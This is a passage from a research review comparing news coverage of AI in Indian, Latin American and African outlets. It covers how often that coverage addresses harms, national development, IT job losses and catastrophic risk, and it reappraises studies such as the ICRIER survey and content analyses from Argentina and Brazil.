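| All articles downloaded | 4,957 | 484 | 4,846 | 18,399 |
| Articles reporting a harm | 1,255 | 206 | 2,114 | 7,983 |
| Harm articles as % of all | 25.3 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| Articles on malicious use | 434 | 67 | 804 | 2,484 |
| As % of harm articles | 34.6 | 32.5 | 38.0 | 31.1 |
| As % of all articles | 8.8 | 13.8 | 16.6 | 13.5 |

Malicious use accounts for a larger share of harm articles in Indian outlets than in American ones (34.6% against 31.1%), but a smaller share of all articles about AI (8.8% against 13.5%). Someone who reads everything Indian outlets publish about AI therefore comes across malicious use less often than an American reader does. The share of all articles is more relevant to the claim that development stories dominate.

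The preprint's 7.2% figure for existential risk represents about 1,180 of 16,312 articles. The share falls to 2.8% when measured against all 42,853 articles.

The third row of the table shows the share of articles that described a harm, a figure neither study reports. It was only a quarter in India, compared with more than two-fifths in South Africa, Britain and the United States. This fits the idea that Indian outlets present AI as an opportunity. But the low share does not seem to be a feature of the Global South, since South Africa's share was almost the same as those of Britain and the United States, and Israel's, at 19%, was lower than India's.

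An article that reports no harm is not necessarily hopeful about AI. The search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system", and some articles will have mentioned AI only in passing. An outlet that publishes many short items about new phones would have a low share of harm stories even if it took no view of AI. Studies of Indian coverage as a whole are needed to find out what the other three-quarters of the articles were about.

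### Missing outlets and languages

Both studies lost most of their articles before the analysis began. The team behind the preprint could download 26% of its filtered list, compared with 17.5% for the later study. Without the paywalled articles, only free news was left to analyze. Most people may read free news, but ministers, officials and executives are more likely to pay for a newspaper, and the coverage they see could be different.

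For the preprint, the team also dropped every outlet that lacked a suitable rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates the political leaning of news organisations. This cut the list from 600 websites to 277. Large, internationally known outlets are presumably more likely to have a rating, so this step may have removed more small African and Asian websites than American ones. Dividing the regional samples by rating also produces very small groups. For example, right-leaning outlets lead the Asian coverage of existential risk, but that finding rests on 25 articles, so each article accounts for four percentage points.

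Every article in both studies is in English, which excludes newspapers in French, Arabic, Portuguese, Swahili or Hausa. The four African countries are all former British colonies, and Allaham and colleagues acknowledge that this history may influence how their press writes about AI. Both studies also classify articles by the website that published them, so a Reuters report on an Indian website counts as Indian coverage. The figures therefore don't measure how much of the reporting on existential risk was local. Neither study includes articles from Latin America, so they provide no evidence for or against the claim there.

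## Indian coverage of AI as national development and as a threat to IT jobs

Allaham and colleagues' data do not show the subjects of the Indian articles that reported no harm from AI. Piper and Pearman give a better idea of the likely tone of those articles. Their Indian sample, which covers January 2022 to September 2024, has 3,167 articles on AI from three English-language dailies, the Times of India (1,766), the Hindustan Times (902) and The Hindu (499), plus 1,000 articles from the same newspapers on other subjects.

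Piper and Pearman found that the odds of an article on AI being positive rather than negative were about 5.5 times as high in the Indian newspapers they studied as in the North American ones. If a North American newspaper printed one positive article for each negative one, an Indian newspaper would print five or six. They also had language models judge whether the moral of each article was a warning, and the odds of that were about half as high in India. Among articles of similar tone, the odds of a warning were only about a fifth lower in India, so most of the difference was associated with tone.

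These figures do not show that Indian journalists are especially hopeful about AI, because Indian newspapers were also more positive than North American ones on other subjects, by about the same margin. The tone of Chinese newspapers, by contrast, compared more favourably with the North American tone on AI than on other subjects. The three Indian dailies may sound hopeful about AI because they sound hopeful about most things, or because North American newspapers are unusually gloomy. The study's subtitle, which refers to the "cautionary bias" of North American news, supports the second explanation.

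*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* looked at particular hopes and fears instead of overall tone. According to a machine-written summary of the study, Indian and Chinese newspapers emphasised technological leadership, economic growth and social progress, while British and American newspapers emphasised misinformation and lost jobs. If the summary is accurate, the study supports the claim that Indian newspapers present AI as national development, but suggests that the threat to jobs is more typical of British and American coverage. The summary gives no sample sizes or percentages, so the size of these differences is unknown.

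*AI Sentiment Meter* (2025), a blogger's analysis, scored headlines from five Indian dailies between January 2024 and December 2025 and found the coverage "broadly cautious". A headline about new AI jobs scored +2, one about job losses scored −2 and a neutral one scored 0, so an average near zero could mean either that most headlines were neutral or that good and bad news cancelled out. The analysis deserves little weight because the blogger picked the headlines, calls the exercise subjective and does not say how many there were.

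Where the outlet is known, all of this evidence comes from English-language national newspapers. The examples below, mostly from 2026, illustrate how Indian outlets write about development and jobs. They are not a systematic sample, so they cannot show how common either frame is.

### AI as a national project

In the development frame, India is poor or has fallen behind, and AI is part of the remedy. The University of Essex's *Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in India* (2024) summarises the official view, in which India remains a poor country despite substantial progress and the government expects AI to make private companies more productive and the state better at using data. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, puts public money into computing power, datasets and Indian AI models. An article about any of these can present a technical purchase as a step in the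 nation's progress.

Journalists can also point to the digital public infrastructure India has already built. These are shared, state-backed systems that banks, companies and government offices can all use, such as the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) for instant payments. *Scaling the summit* (2026), in the engineering institute IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, describes visitors to an AI conference using the Digi Yatra portal to get in and UPI to buy biryani. Readers who already use such systems have some reason to believe that Indian AI could also work on a large scale.

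An essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India (CASI) calls the reasoning behind much of this optimism a "use case" discourse. On this view, India can prosper by building applications for its own social and economic problems, even though a few American companies control the chips, data and models. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, said in 2023 that the trick was "not to look too hard at the technology". According to the essay, poor people in this plan both use the services and supply the data.

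Stories about home-grown language models rest on a different argument, that India should not have to rely on American or Chinese AI. The two arguments conflict when a foreign company announces a data centre, because cheap foreign computing power is good news if applications matter most but at best a mixed blessing if independence does. News coverage can count both home-grown models and foreign investment as progress. exchange4media's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a page of reports from a site that covers the media business, lists "sovereign models" and "Big Tech investments" together as signs that Delhi is at the centre of a global shift in power.

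### The New Delhi summit

The India AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. It was the fourth of the government summits that began at Bletchley Park, and the first in a developing country. According to Shaastra, it drew more than 500,000 visits over six days. News outlets all had the same material from the summit but used it quite differently.

exchange4media presented the summit mainly as a national and commercial success, though one of its reports covered a discussion of how data centres could serve the public. ThePrint, a news website, had a wider mix of stories, much of it political news from the summit rather than news about AI. It reported on the stalls of Reliance Jio, OpenAI and Google and on the closing declaration, which 88 countries had endorsed by then. Its *AI summit* page also lists a court's decision to grant bail to nine opposition activists who had protested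 at the summit, and an opinion piece that calls India the AI world's "most valuable unpaid intern".

The Wire's *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026) was more hostile. Its author, Apar Gupta, is a lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, and the article first appeared on Tech Policy Press as *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026). He opened with the eviction of homeless people from the road to the venue. From an analysis of the summit's 793 public events, he concluded that the government and large technology companies set its agenda. After the event The Wire also ran a milder column, carried on the repost site QOSHE as *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). It praised the "optics" before turning to the gains and losses.

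A column from the Indian Express on the same repost site, *AI anxiety can turn into an advantage for Atmanirbhar India* (2026), judged the summit a success. ("Atmanirbhar" means self-reliant.) It named three fundamental issues, the first two being whether AI would speed up growth and whether it would create or destroy jobs. It also dismissed what it called the "robodog" goof-up by an Indian university, one of several embarrassments at the summit. Khan's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), on the site Counterview, was more critical and described allegations that exhibitors had passed off imported technology as Indian. The two writers disagree about the summit but judge it by much the same standard, which is whether India is making its own technology. Gupta's criticism goes further, because he objects to who decides what the technology is for.

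Catastrophic risk had been central to the first summit at Bletchley Park. ThePrint's *'Global summit-turned-hype show' to 'unignorable market'* quoted the British magazine the Economist as saying that "an earnest discussion of risks" had turned into something like a giant trade show. This is only weak evidence that such concerns reach India from abroad, since the article was a round-up of foreign coverage and would naturally quote foreigners.

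Foreign reporting did not consistently focus more on catastrophe either. *India kicks off AI Impact Summit amid rising safety concerns* (Hubenko and Kapoor, 2026) was published by the German broadcaster DW, with material from AFP, dpa and Reuters. The concerns in its opening paragraph were job security and child safety. Other foreign outlets asked whether India could compete. In ThePrint's *Foreign media isn't convinced of India's AI dreams. Patronising headlines tell all* (2026), the columnist Shailaja Bajpai collected verdicts from Bloomberg, the Financial Times and the Economist, which found India short of chips, computing infrastructure, electricity and water. These are also stories about national development, but they show India doing badly. Journalists from London and New York seem to find the same frame natural when they write about India.

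A handful of articles and headline lists cannot establish how much attention the Indian press gave to catastrophic risk that week.

### Why the IT industry dominates stories about jobs

India's IT companies write software, maintain computer systems and process paperwork for clients around the world, and they have given many graduates a first white-collar job. In *AI and Jobs*, Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026) put the number of software developers in India at nearly five million, many of them doing standardised work that generative AI can speed up considerably. They note that Indian IT shares fall whenever someone announces a major advance in AI. The American investor Vinod Khosla has predicted that AI will replace all IT services within five years.

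Journalists can cover the threat to IT jobs without believing in superintelligence. If one programmer with an AI tool can do the work of three, a company that charges clients for each programmer's time could lose revenue, and next year's graduates could find fewer jobs. This threat also belongs to the development frame, because IT jobs are one of the main ways India has grown richer. An article about fewer vacancies for young programmers could reasonably count under either frame, which makes it harder to say which one dominates.

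The worry about IT jobs predates ChatGPT's effect on hiring. In *AI and Services-Led Growth*, Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2023) studied vacancies on India's largest jobs website and found that demand for AI skills in services had grown almost exponentially since 2016. Establishments whose demand for these skills rose advertised fewer other jobs and offered lower pay for those jobs.

Mishra and colleagues examined what generative AI had done since. Their study for the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a Delhi think tank, surveyed IT companies in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI supported the study, and the idea for it came from discussions with OpenAI staff in January 2025. The sample was 651 respondents, not 650 firms as news reports usually say, because the researchers interviewed more than one person at some large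 companies with several offices.

The survey asked respondents whether AI had changed the number of workers their organisation was hiring, and 65% said it had reduced hiring, 24% said it had increased hiring and 11% said it had made no major difference. At entry level, 55% reported that employment had fallen over the previous two years and 35% that it had risen. At mid level, more respondents reported a rise (42%) than a fall (25%), while at senior level 82% reported no change.

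The study's main conclusion is that there is "no evidence to support apocalyptic predictions" of large-scale job losses. This is compatible with the hiring figures, because a company can halve its graduate recruitment without dismissing anyone. ICRIER's *AI and Jobs* summary page also calls the slowdown "fairly modest", but the survey provides less support for that. It mostly asked about the direction of change, not its size, so the 65% could include companies that cut recruitment by 2% and companies that cut it by 60%. The results for business divisions support the description better. On a scale where −1 meant a modest decrease in team size, the averages for divisions that respondents considered most affected by AI ranged from −0.15 to −0.70.

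Mishra and colleagues also found that demand had grown most for the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software developers and statisticians. They take this as a sign that AI complements skilled workers instead of replacing them. That may be right, but the pattern is based on only 14 occupations, and expanding IT companies would want more developers than lawyers even without AI. An occupation can also grow overall while its junior jobs disappear. When asked which roles AI was phasing out across the industry, respondents most often named clerical work and data entry, followed by manual software testing and entry-level programming.

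### Reassurance and warning from the same survey

ICRIER and OpenAI published the findings on 14 February 2026, two days before the summit. The press release emphasised that AI was not causing mass job displacement. Analytics Insight ran it as *India's IT Sector is Successfully Navigating GenAI Transition* (2026), and the Indian news agency IANS barely changed the headline for *India's IT sector successfully navigates GenAI transition*. The trade site IT Voice printed the release almost word for word. The Bridge Chronicle wrote in *India's IT Industry Adopts Generative AI While Avoiding Large-Scale Job Losses* that the findings offered "some reassurance".

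Other outlets were more cautious. A Press Trust of India report, published as Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026), opened by saying that ICRIER and OpenAI had "sought to downplay fears" of disruption, wording that attributes the reassurance to organisations that might want to give it. *Is AI causing mass job loss in Indian IT sector* (2026), on the website india.com, described the study as "OpenAI-backed". Greater Kashmir wrote of paradoxes, contrasting slower entry-level hiring with the demand for AI skills, and a promise of four million new jobs with the risk of displacement.

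The survey would also have supported the headline "Nearly two in three Indian IT employers say AI has cut hiring". That headline would be accurate but would need some context. IANS quoted the study's caution that the slowdown fits wider industry trends since the pandemic and cannot be attributed to AI alone. The reassuring headlines also needed context, starting with the 65% of employers who said AI had cut hiring.

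A single figure from the survey can be reported as a productivity gain or as a threat to jobs. Respondents named 1,928 divisions as the most affected by AI. In 731 of them the team had shrunk while output had grown, and in 208 the team had grown while output had shrunk. IANS reported this ratio of 3.5 to 1 as productivity gains outnumbering declines. A newspaper worried about unemployment could have reported that 38% of the 1,928 divisions were producing more with fewer people.

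In an August article, *AI won't create India's jobs crisis, but it could deepen it*, Mahajan, Sharma and Wadhwa (2026) took a gloomier view, arguing that educated young people already face a difficult job market with fewer middle-skill openings. This does not contradict the ICRIER survey, because Mishra and colleagues asked mainly whether the industry was collapsing, while Mahajan and colleagues were concerned with people who have not yet entered it.

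### Indian critics of the hype

Some Indian writers reject the optimism for reasons that have little to do with IT jobs. Vipra (2024), in *What Would a People-centred AI Policy for India Look Like?*, published in the Economic & Political Weekly, would measure technological leadership by whether technology solves real problems rather than by the number of start-ups or the money they raise. She also doesn't think a country becomes sovereign when its government gains more power over its own people. The India Forum (2026) accepts AI as a way to pursue growth but warns that India's plans are tied to American companies with enormous market power and the backing of the Trump administration.

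Policy Circle's *AI hype risks misguided policy choices for India* comes closer to treating AI as a threat to jobs. It argues that India, which needs about eight million new jobs a year, should make companies set limits on automation. It also recommends treating AI as a "normal technology", a view associated with the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to take decades to transform different industries, as electricity did. Readers who accept this view will doubt predictions of sudden riches, and probably those of sudden catastrophe.

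These critics object to misplaced priorities, foreign power and unemployment. A newspaper could therefore publish all of them and become much more sceptical of AI without paying any more attention to catastrophic risk. Indian writers who fear that humans could lose control of AI would be making a separate argument, and criticism of hype is not evidence of how often newspapers publish them.

### Who sets the hopeful tone

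Coverage may be hopeful partly because reporters rely on government and company sources. In the ICRIER story, an AI company supported a study, the press release presented the results as a success, and a news agency sent out a story with nearly the same headline. If Gupta is right about the summit's programme, reporters who covered the summit would also have heard mainly from officials and companies. But official sources also helped draw attention to fears of job losses. *Return of Luddite Fears in AI Era* (Sinha, 2025), a New Indian Express column, drew on a chapter about AI and employment in the government's Economic Survey.

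Evidence from Britain suggests that industry sources are not enough to make coverage hopeful. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of reporting by six British outlets and found that most articles were tied to industry concerns and that industry supplied more sources than any other group. Yet *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* places the British press among the more dystopian of those it compared. The two studies cover different periods, so the comparison is rough.

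The other explanation is that India does have a lot to gain from AI. A reporter who thinks that AI could bring better medical advice to villages without doctors may be right, and can reach that view without prompting from the government. Bajpai's column is a small example of this attitude. She conceded that the foreign criticisms of India's AI ambitions were "all true" but still found many of the headlines patronising. Someone who shares the national goal but doesn't admire how the government pursues it might react this way.

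Both explanations are hard to reconcile with Piper and Pearman's finding that Indian newspapers are more positive by the same margin on other subjects, which OpenAI's publicity and hopes for Indian AI would not affect. A broader version of the first explanation might work if Indian newspapers rely heavily on official and company sources whatever the subject. The ICRIER coverage is good evidence that sources shape individual stories, but the general tone probably has causes that predate the interest in AI.

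The timing of coverage could show more about the government's influence on the press. *Artificial Intelligence Governance as Policy Discourse* (Sumit et al.) used software to analyse official Indian documents on AI. Applying the same method to newspapers month by month would show whether themes such as home-grown models appeared in the press before or after ministers took them up. If they usually appeared in the press first, it would be hard to argue that the government had set the agenda.

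## Content analyses of the press in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico

Research on AI news in Latin America mostly uses articles in Portuguese and Spanish, so it avoids the reliance on English that limits the Indian evidence. Several researchers read and coded the articles themselves, so they could record whom an article quotes or which risks it raises, as well as its tone. However, most of the hand-coded samples are small, and none of the samples described here extends beyond July 2024.

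### Brazil

Essenfelder and Ranieri (2026), in *Cobertura jornalística sobre Inteligência Artificial*, examined the January 2024 print editions of Folha de S.Paulo and O Globo, two of Brazil's largest newspapers. They collected 134 articles containing the phrase "inteligência artificial" and discarded 30 that mentioned AI only incidentally. One of these reported a judge's remarks about the songwriter Chico Buarque, and AI came up only because the judge was speaking at an event about it. This left 52 articles from each newspaper. The researchers recorded each article's genre, section, subject and sources, and judged whether it presented AI positively, negatively or neutrally.

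About 55 articles were neutral, 26 positive and 23 negative, but tone varied greatly by subject. Economics and politics together accounted for 65 articles. Those on economics were mostly positive, associating AI with efficiency and opportunity, and only four were negative. Of those on politics, 13 were negative and none was positive. They used the vocabulary of manipulation, false information and lack of control, while Brazilians were debating whether social media companies should be held responsible for defamation and election disinformation. A researcher could therefore find coverage in the same two newspapers positive or negative depending on which pages were sampled.

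O Globo and Folha also differed in tone. About four in five O Globo articles were neutral, in both news and opinion. In Folha, 43% of news articles were positive and 33% negative, while 60% of opinion pieces were negative and none was positive. These percentages imply that roughly 20 of the 23 negative articles appeared in Folha, so a study of O Globo alone would have found almost no criticism of AI that month.

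Most articles relied on one or two sources, and seven named none. The most common source was a quotation taken from another news outlet, followed by company representatives and market analysts. Essenfelder and Ranieri conclude that the coverage was superficial and uncritical. The figures on sources support "superficial" better than "uncritical", since nearly as many articles were negative as positive. January was also an unusual month because some of the stories came from the World Economic Forum in Davos, which probably increased the share about business and politics.

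João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 and found Folha's reporting fairly critical. According to the University of Manchester's summary, Folha, the New York Times and De Volkskrant all commonly expressed existential fears by comparing AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Readers of at least one large Brazilian newspaper had therefore come across the idea of catastrophic AI by 2023, although the summary gives no figure for how often.

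Magalhães and Smit also found that journalists treated AI as inevitable but left its direction open. Even a gloomy article can therefore leave readers with the impression that nobody can stop AI. Magalhães argues that presenting AI as inevitable served the interests of large technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance to how AI is being developed and rolled out.

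### Argentina

The two Argentine studies overlap by only about a week, and the best-known public warnings about AI came just after the earlier one ended. For *Otra máquina le ganó al hombre* ("Another machine beat man"), Sandoval (2024) used Google searches on 28 February and 1 March 2023 to collect articles about AI, robots and automation from La Nación, Infobae, MDZ Online, Clarín and Página/12. Removing duplicates and irrelevant results left 1,263 articles. The oldest, from Clarín, dates from 2001, but those from MDZ Online go back only to 2019. He coded a sample of 295 by hand.

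Sandoval classified hopes and fears by adapting a scheme by the researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, which pairs each hope about intelligent machines with a fear. For example, people hope that machines will make work easier but fear that they will make workers obsolete. People also hope that machines will give them dominance over others but fear that the machines will rise up against them. Sandoval added deception and surveillance to the fears.

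Almost two-thirds of the articles mentioned a hope and about a third mentioned a fear. The most common hope was easier work, with 94 mentions, and the most common fear was obsolescence, with 48. Deception was the second most common fear overall, but in Infobae, the country's most-read news site, the most common fear was a machine uprising. Sandoval does not give the total number of mentions of uprisings in his text, but it can be estimated from his other figures. The 48 mentions of obsolescence were 39% of all fears, so there were about 123 fears in total, of which about 75 were not about obsolescence. Uprisings were no more common than deception, so they had at most about 37 mentions in the 295 articles.

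Nearly a quarter of the articles expressed neither hope nor fear. Many of these were light items about what an AI program had produced, such as pictures of Lionel Messi as an old man or of Argentine provinces as film villains. Sandoval suggests that such articles make AI seem ordinary and may reduce anxiety about it. If so, newspapers could influence what readers think of the risks without discussing them.

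Sandoval also used a program that scores each sentence from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The mean for all 63,736 sentences was 3.35, slightly above the midpoint. It rose to 4.28 for the 1,513 sentences that the program scored with high confidence, which he takes as further evidence of favourable coverage. This higher mean is weaker evidence than the counts of hopes and fears, because roughly half of the high-confidence sentences must have come from MDZ Online, which supplied only 16% of the articles. MDZ's mean was 4.75 and the other four outlets' means were between 3.58 and 3.86, so the overall mean could not otherwise have reached 4.28.

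Businesspeople made up 42% of the sources in the Argentine coverage and academics or scientists about a third, while officials and ordinary users were rare. Sandoval notes that the Reuters Institute's study of British news found a business share of 33%. But business sources outnumbered academics by two to one in Britain, compared with about 1.3 to one in Argentina. Argentine readers therefore heard somewhat more from companies than British readers did, but also much more from scientists. The comparison only partly supports the idea that southern newspapers are more hopeful because they quote more executives.

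The five outlets have very different politics, but Sandoval found their treatment of AI very similar. La Nación is conservative, and Página/12 is a progressive newspaper that supported the government of the time. His statistical measure of similarity is weak, because it compares how often each outlet uses each word. Articles about AI all repeat words like "intelligence", "artificial" and "technology", so an enthusiastic outlet and an alarmist one could look nearly the same by this measure. The hand coding is more convincing. Hopes outnumbered fears in every outlet, though by 2.3 to one in Infobae and only 1.3 to one in Página/12. Página/12 also quoted slightly more academics than businesspeople.

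About half of the articles with an identifiable location concerned events in the United States, and less than a fifth concerned Argentina or its region. The local stories were often about farming, such as a system for spraying crops. The outlets wrote more than four-fifths of these local stories themselves, compared with 44% of all articles. They took another 23% of all articles from agencies or other newspapers. Sandoval could not establish the origin of the remaining 33%, some of which looked like company press material. For instance, Infobae and Clarín both announced on the same day that Spotify had launched an AI disc jockey.

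Sandoval coded 295 articles for both their origin and the fears they expressed, so researchers could use his published dataset to check whether stories about machine uprisings came disproportionately from agencies and foreign newspapers. This would be an easy first test of the claim about imported warnings, though they would have to split his category for these sources, which combines agencies with newspapers such as the Washington Post.

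*Encuadres en la cobertura sobre IA en Argentina* (Azzara, 2023) examines 20 articles each from Infobae, TN, Clarín, La Nación and A24. Azzara chose the articles that the sites ranked as most relevant in the second week of June 2023, and they date from 22 February to 17 June. During that period, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

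Azzara identified four frames: effects on work and production, content for social media and leisure, consequences for the future, and regulation. More than half of the articles described uses of AI in production, more efficient tools or better processes. A24 often linked these to Argentine industry. All five outlets presented the effects on work as more positive than negative. Many other articles explained how to use a new tool or copy a viral image.

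Of the 100 articles Azzara studied, 23 dealt exclusively with how AI would affect the future of humanity, and 16 of those were bleak. Yet most references to the future across all 100 articles were hopeful. Journalists seem to have been more pessimistic when the future was their subject than when they mentioned it in passing. The 16 bleak articles may include predictions of mass unemployment as well as loss of control, so they are not a count of stories about catastrophic risk. But they show that gloomy predictions about humanity were fairly easy to find in Argentina's most popular outlets.

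Articles that used the regulation frame mostly portrayed regulation negatively. Some associated it with a loss of freedom, while others criticised how governments were going about it. Articles devoted to regulation covered the European Union's efforts.

Azzara's sample is limited because each site's ranking depends on an algorithm that can change from day to day. He also describes no check by a second coder. Attributing the difference between the two studies to the warnings of spring 2023 would be risky, because only three outlets appear in both and the studies use different categories.

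### Chile

ILIA's *Percepción*, the chapter on public perception in the 2023 Latin American AI Index, contains two studies. The first used software to analyse 17,384 articles published in 12 countries between late 2022 and May 2023. Across the region, 42% were positive, about 13% negative and the rest neutral. In Argentina, Chile and Uruguay combined, only 9% were negative. Brazil had nearly twice the regional share of negative articles, roughly in line with the 22% that Essenfelder and Ranieri found in a manual analysis several months later.

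Posts on Twitter were much less favourable. Across the region, 31% were negative and 23% positive, and in the group that includes Chile 51% were negative. Twitter users are not a representative sample of Chileans or Argentines, as the chapter acknowledges, but the contrast is a reason not to infer public optimism from hopeful newspaper coverage. ILIA might help to measure how often the development frame appears, but it also adopts that frame. It presents pessimism mainly as a problem, because it could discourage investment and make it harder for the region to catch up with richer countries.

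The chapter's second study covers only Chile. Researchers from FAIR, a Chilean centre that studies the future of AI, collected 2,622 articles published between 2008 and 2022 in El Mercurio, La Tercera, La Cuarta and Diario Financiero. Only El Mercurio's articles go back before 2020, so the jump in coverage that year comes partly from adding the other three newspapers. All four belong to large business groups, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing them may have exaggerated the prominence of business news.

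A topic model identified 30 themes, including company announcements, start-up funding, mining, retail and banking, along with philosophy and the arts. The theme on the future of work was generally optimistic, with headlines such as "More jobs and wealth hand in hand with AI". Within the robotics theme, several headlines declared that machines would never surpass people, and some articles criticised catastrophic views of AI. A count of articles that mention catastrophic risk would therefore include some that ridicule the fear of superintelligent machines and hardly warn readers about the risk.

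Because the topic model revealed little about criticism, the researchers built a dictionary of terms for particular harms. Privacy and data protection came up most often, partly because the word "cybersecurity" was common. Social and environmental damage also scored highly, but most of those mentions were of climate change, often in articles that presented AI as a solution to it. The same category included "colonialism" and "extractivism", which appeared far less often. Precarious work, racial discrimination and a lack of transparency received little attention. This method counts words regardless of context, so a high score for a harm does not necessarily mean that articles blamed AI for it.

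*From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism* (Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues, 2025), a journal article by an overlapping team, extends the analysis by a year to include 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The study covers nearly 7,000 articles published in four Chilean newspapers between 2008 and 2023, making it the largest single-country Latin American study described here. It describes a shift from industry hype towards criticism, so the low level of criticism in the earlier sample may be out of date.

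A much smaller study, *Artificial Intelligence in National Media* (Wladdimiro Quevedo, 2022), analysed 103 articles from Chile and Sweden. In both countries the articles presented AI as good for the economy but expressed uncertainty about jobs and about what would happen if China won the "AI race". The study is a bachelor's thesis based on one student's interpretation of a small sample, so it can't establish how common these views were. But because the economic optimism also appeared in Sweden, a rich country, the study gives a slight reason not to attribute such optimism to a country's position in the South.

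### Mexico and the wider Spanish-language press

None of these studies gives a separate figure for Mexico. ILIA groups it with Costa Rica and Panama, and in that group positive articles outnumbered neutral ones. Mexico may well account for most of that result because of its size, but the chapter does not show this.

*Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) also covers the Mexican newspapers El Universal and La Razón, along with four Spanish-language outlets from Argentina, one from Chile and two from Spain. The researchers took up to 100 articles on AI or big data from each of the nine outlets, 826 in total, published from December 2020 to July 2024. They compared these with 836 English articles published in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States from October 2019 to July 2024. They ran a topic model on each set, then read typical articles and grouped the topics into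 six broad narratives.

Job losses, labour disputes, education and AI-generated pictures were more prominent in the Spanish-language articles. One Mexican story reported outrage over an AI filter applied to the Virgin of Guadalupe. The English articles gave more attention to surveillance by companies and police, and only they had separate topics for US-China rivalry and for corporate investment. Paganoni and Becerra suggest that differences between labour markets may explain the greater attention to jobs in Spanish. The choice of outlets probably explains some of the other differences, since the English set includes the Wall Street Journal and the Australian Financial Review and the Spanish set has no business daily.

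The absence of an investment topic in Spanish may be consistent with Sandoval's finding that companies dominate AI news in Argentina. Argentine outlets could rely heavily on companies for stories about products while publishing few articles for investors. A topic model would probably separate a report that Google has launched a chatbot from a report that Google's shares have risen.

The "AI versus human" narrative that Paganoni and Becerra identify includes warnings of human extinction through loss of control or competition between companies and states. It had about the same weight in both languages, which is evidence that the Spanish-language press does not ignore the subject. But the narrative also includes articles about whether a computer can be creative or match the human brain, so extinction could still come up considerably more often in one language than in the other.

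### Whether the region shares one pattern

Articles about products and business tend to be favourable, and unemployment is a prominent fear in Argentina and in the Spanish-language press generally. Neither feature is unique to Latin America, since companies also dominate AI news in Britain. Dependency on foreign firms, the third theme in the general claim, is much harder to find in these counts. The Chilean newspapers seldom used the vocabulary of colonialism, and the Spanish articles had no separate topic for geopolitical rivalry. An Argentine report of a product launch in California may be a symptom of dependency without presenting it as a problem. In this research, concern about dependency seems to come more from the academics than from the newspapers.

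Newspapers in the same country also differ widely, as Folha and O Globo do. *La inteligencia artificial en el entorno mediático* (Yucra-Mamani, Aragón-Cruz and Torres-Cruz, 2024) also found differences between outlets in its study of Peru. It coded 302 articles from January to June 2023, of which 103 came from Peruvian outlets and 199 from three foreign ones, CNN en Español, Euronews and El País. Overall, 53% of the articles favoured AI, but the share was 63% in the Peruvian outlets and 48% in the foreign ones.

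Criticism of AI in Peru does not seem to come only from abroad. In La República, a Peruvian daily, 24 of 55 articles were against AI, a higher proportion than in any of the foreign outlets, compared with one of 27 in its competitor El Comercio. The coding had low reliability, with a coefficient of 0.40 where 1 is best, so small differences in these figures mean little.

### How often researchers coded catastrophic risk

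None of the categories that these studies report contains only catastrophic risk. The table gives the closest one in each.

| Study | Country and dates | Closest category | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essenfelder and Ranieri | Brazil, January 2024 | None | No figure |
| University of Manchester | Brazil, US and Netherlands, 2020–2023 | Existential fears | Present in all three newspapers, no count |
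| Sandoval | Argentina, 2001 to March 2023 | Machine uprising | At most 37 mentions in 295 articles |
| Azzara | Argentina, February to June 2023 | Bleak future for humanity | 16 of 100 articles |
| ILIA | 12 countries, late 2022 to May 2023 | Current issues and risks of AI | One of eight topics, each with 10–16% of articles |
| Paganoni and Becerra | Argentina, Chile, Mexico and Spain, 2020–2024 | AI versus human | Similar weight in Spanish and English |
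| Yucra-Mamani and colleagues | Peru and foreign outlets, January to June 2023 | Concern | 78 of 302 articles |

Every category in the table is broader than catastrophic risk. "Concern" in the Peruvian study could cover anything from job losses to human extinction, and the articles it classed as unfavourable to AI included one about a racist robot and one about Stephen Hawking's prediction of the end of the human race. A mention of an uprising in Infobae could be a scientist's warning or a joke about a film.

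The claim that Latin American newspapers rarely cover catastrophic risk is therefore untested, and the evidence is slightly against it. The two Argentine figures put the share of articles covering such risk at no more than about one in eight and one in six. Both limits are well above the 2.8% of AI articles that mentioned existential risk in Allaham and colleagues' English-language sample from 27 countries, though the true Argentine shares could be much lower. A researcher could settle the question for Argentina fairly quickly by rereading Azzara's 16 bleak articles and Sandoval's uprising stories and recording what danger each describes, whether the writer takes it seriously and who wrote the article.

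## African online news about AI and who writes it

In *AI Hype Through an African Lens*, Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues (2025) analysed 724 online articles about AI from African news sites in 26 countries, dating from June 2022 to December 2023, and recorded who wrote them. They conclude that Western authors dominate the coverage and that it favours technology and economics over social and ethical questions. If Western authors do dominate, it is more plausible that African readers hear about catastrophic risk mainly from abroad. But the published percentages don't quite support the conclusion about authorship, and the sampling method makes any figure for the whole continent hard to interpret.

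### Who wrote the articles

The most common byline was AFP, with 15% of the articles, or about 109. Research Snipers, a website that covers phones, gadgets and technology companies, came second with 13%. Press releases from companies and other organisations made up 9%, while Reuters supplied 6%, the BBC 2% and CNN 1%. AFP, Research Snipers, Reuters and the press releases together account for 43%, so others wrote much of what African news sites published about AI. AFP, Reuters, the BBC and CNN supplied 24%, close to the 23% of Argentine articles that Sandoval traced to agencies or other newspapers.

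Nkoala and colleagues also grouped the authors by type and region. African journalists, news entities and content creators wrote 29% of the articles, Western news organisations 21%, Western journalists 5% and Asian news organisations 12%. Researchers wrote only 4%. A mixed group that included politicians, lawyers and fact-checkers wrote 9%.

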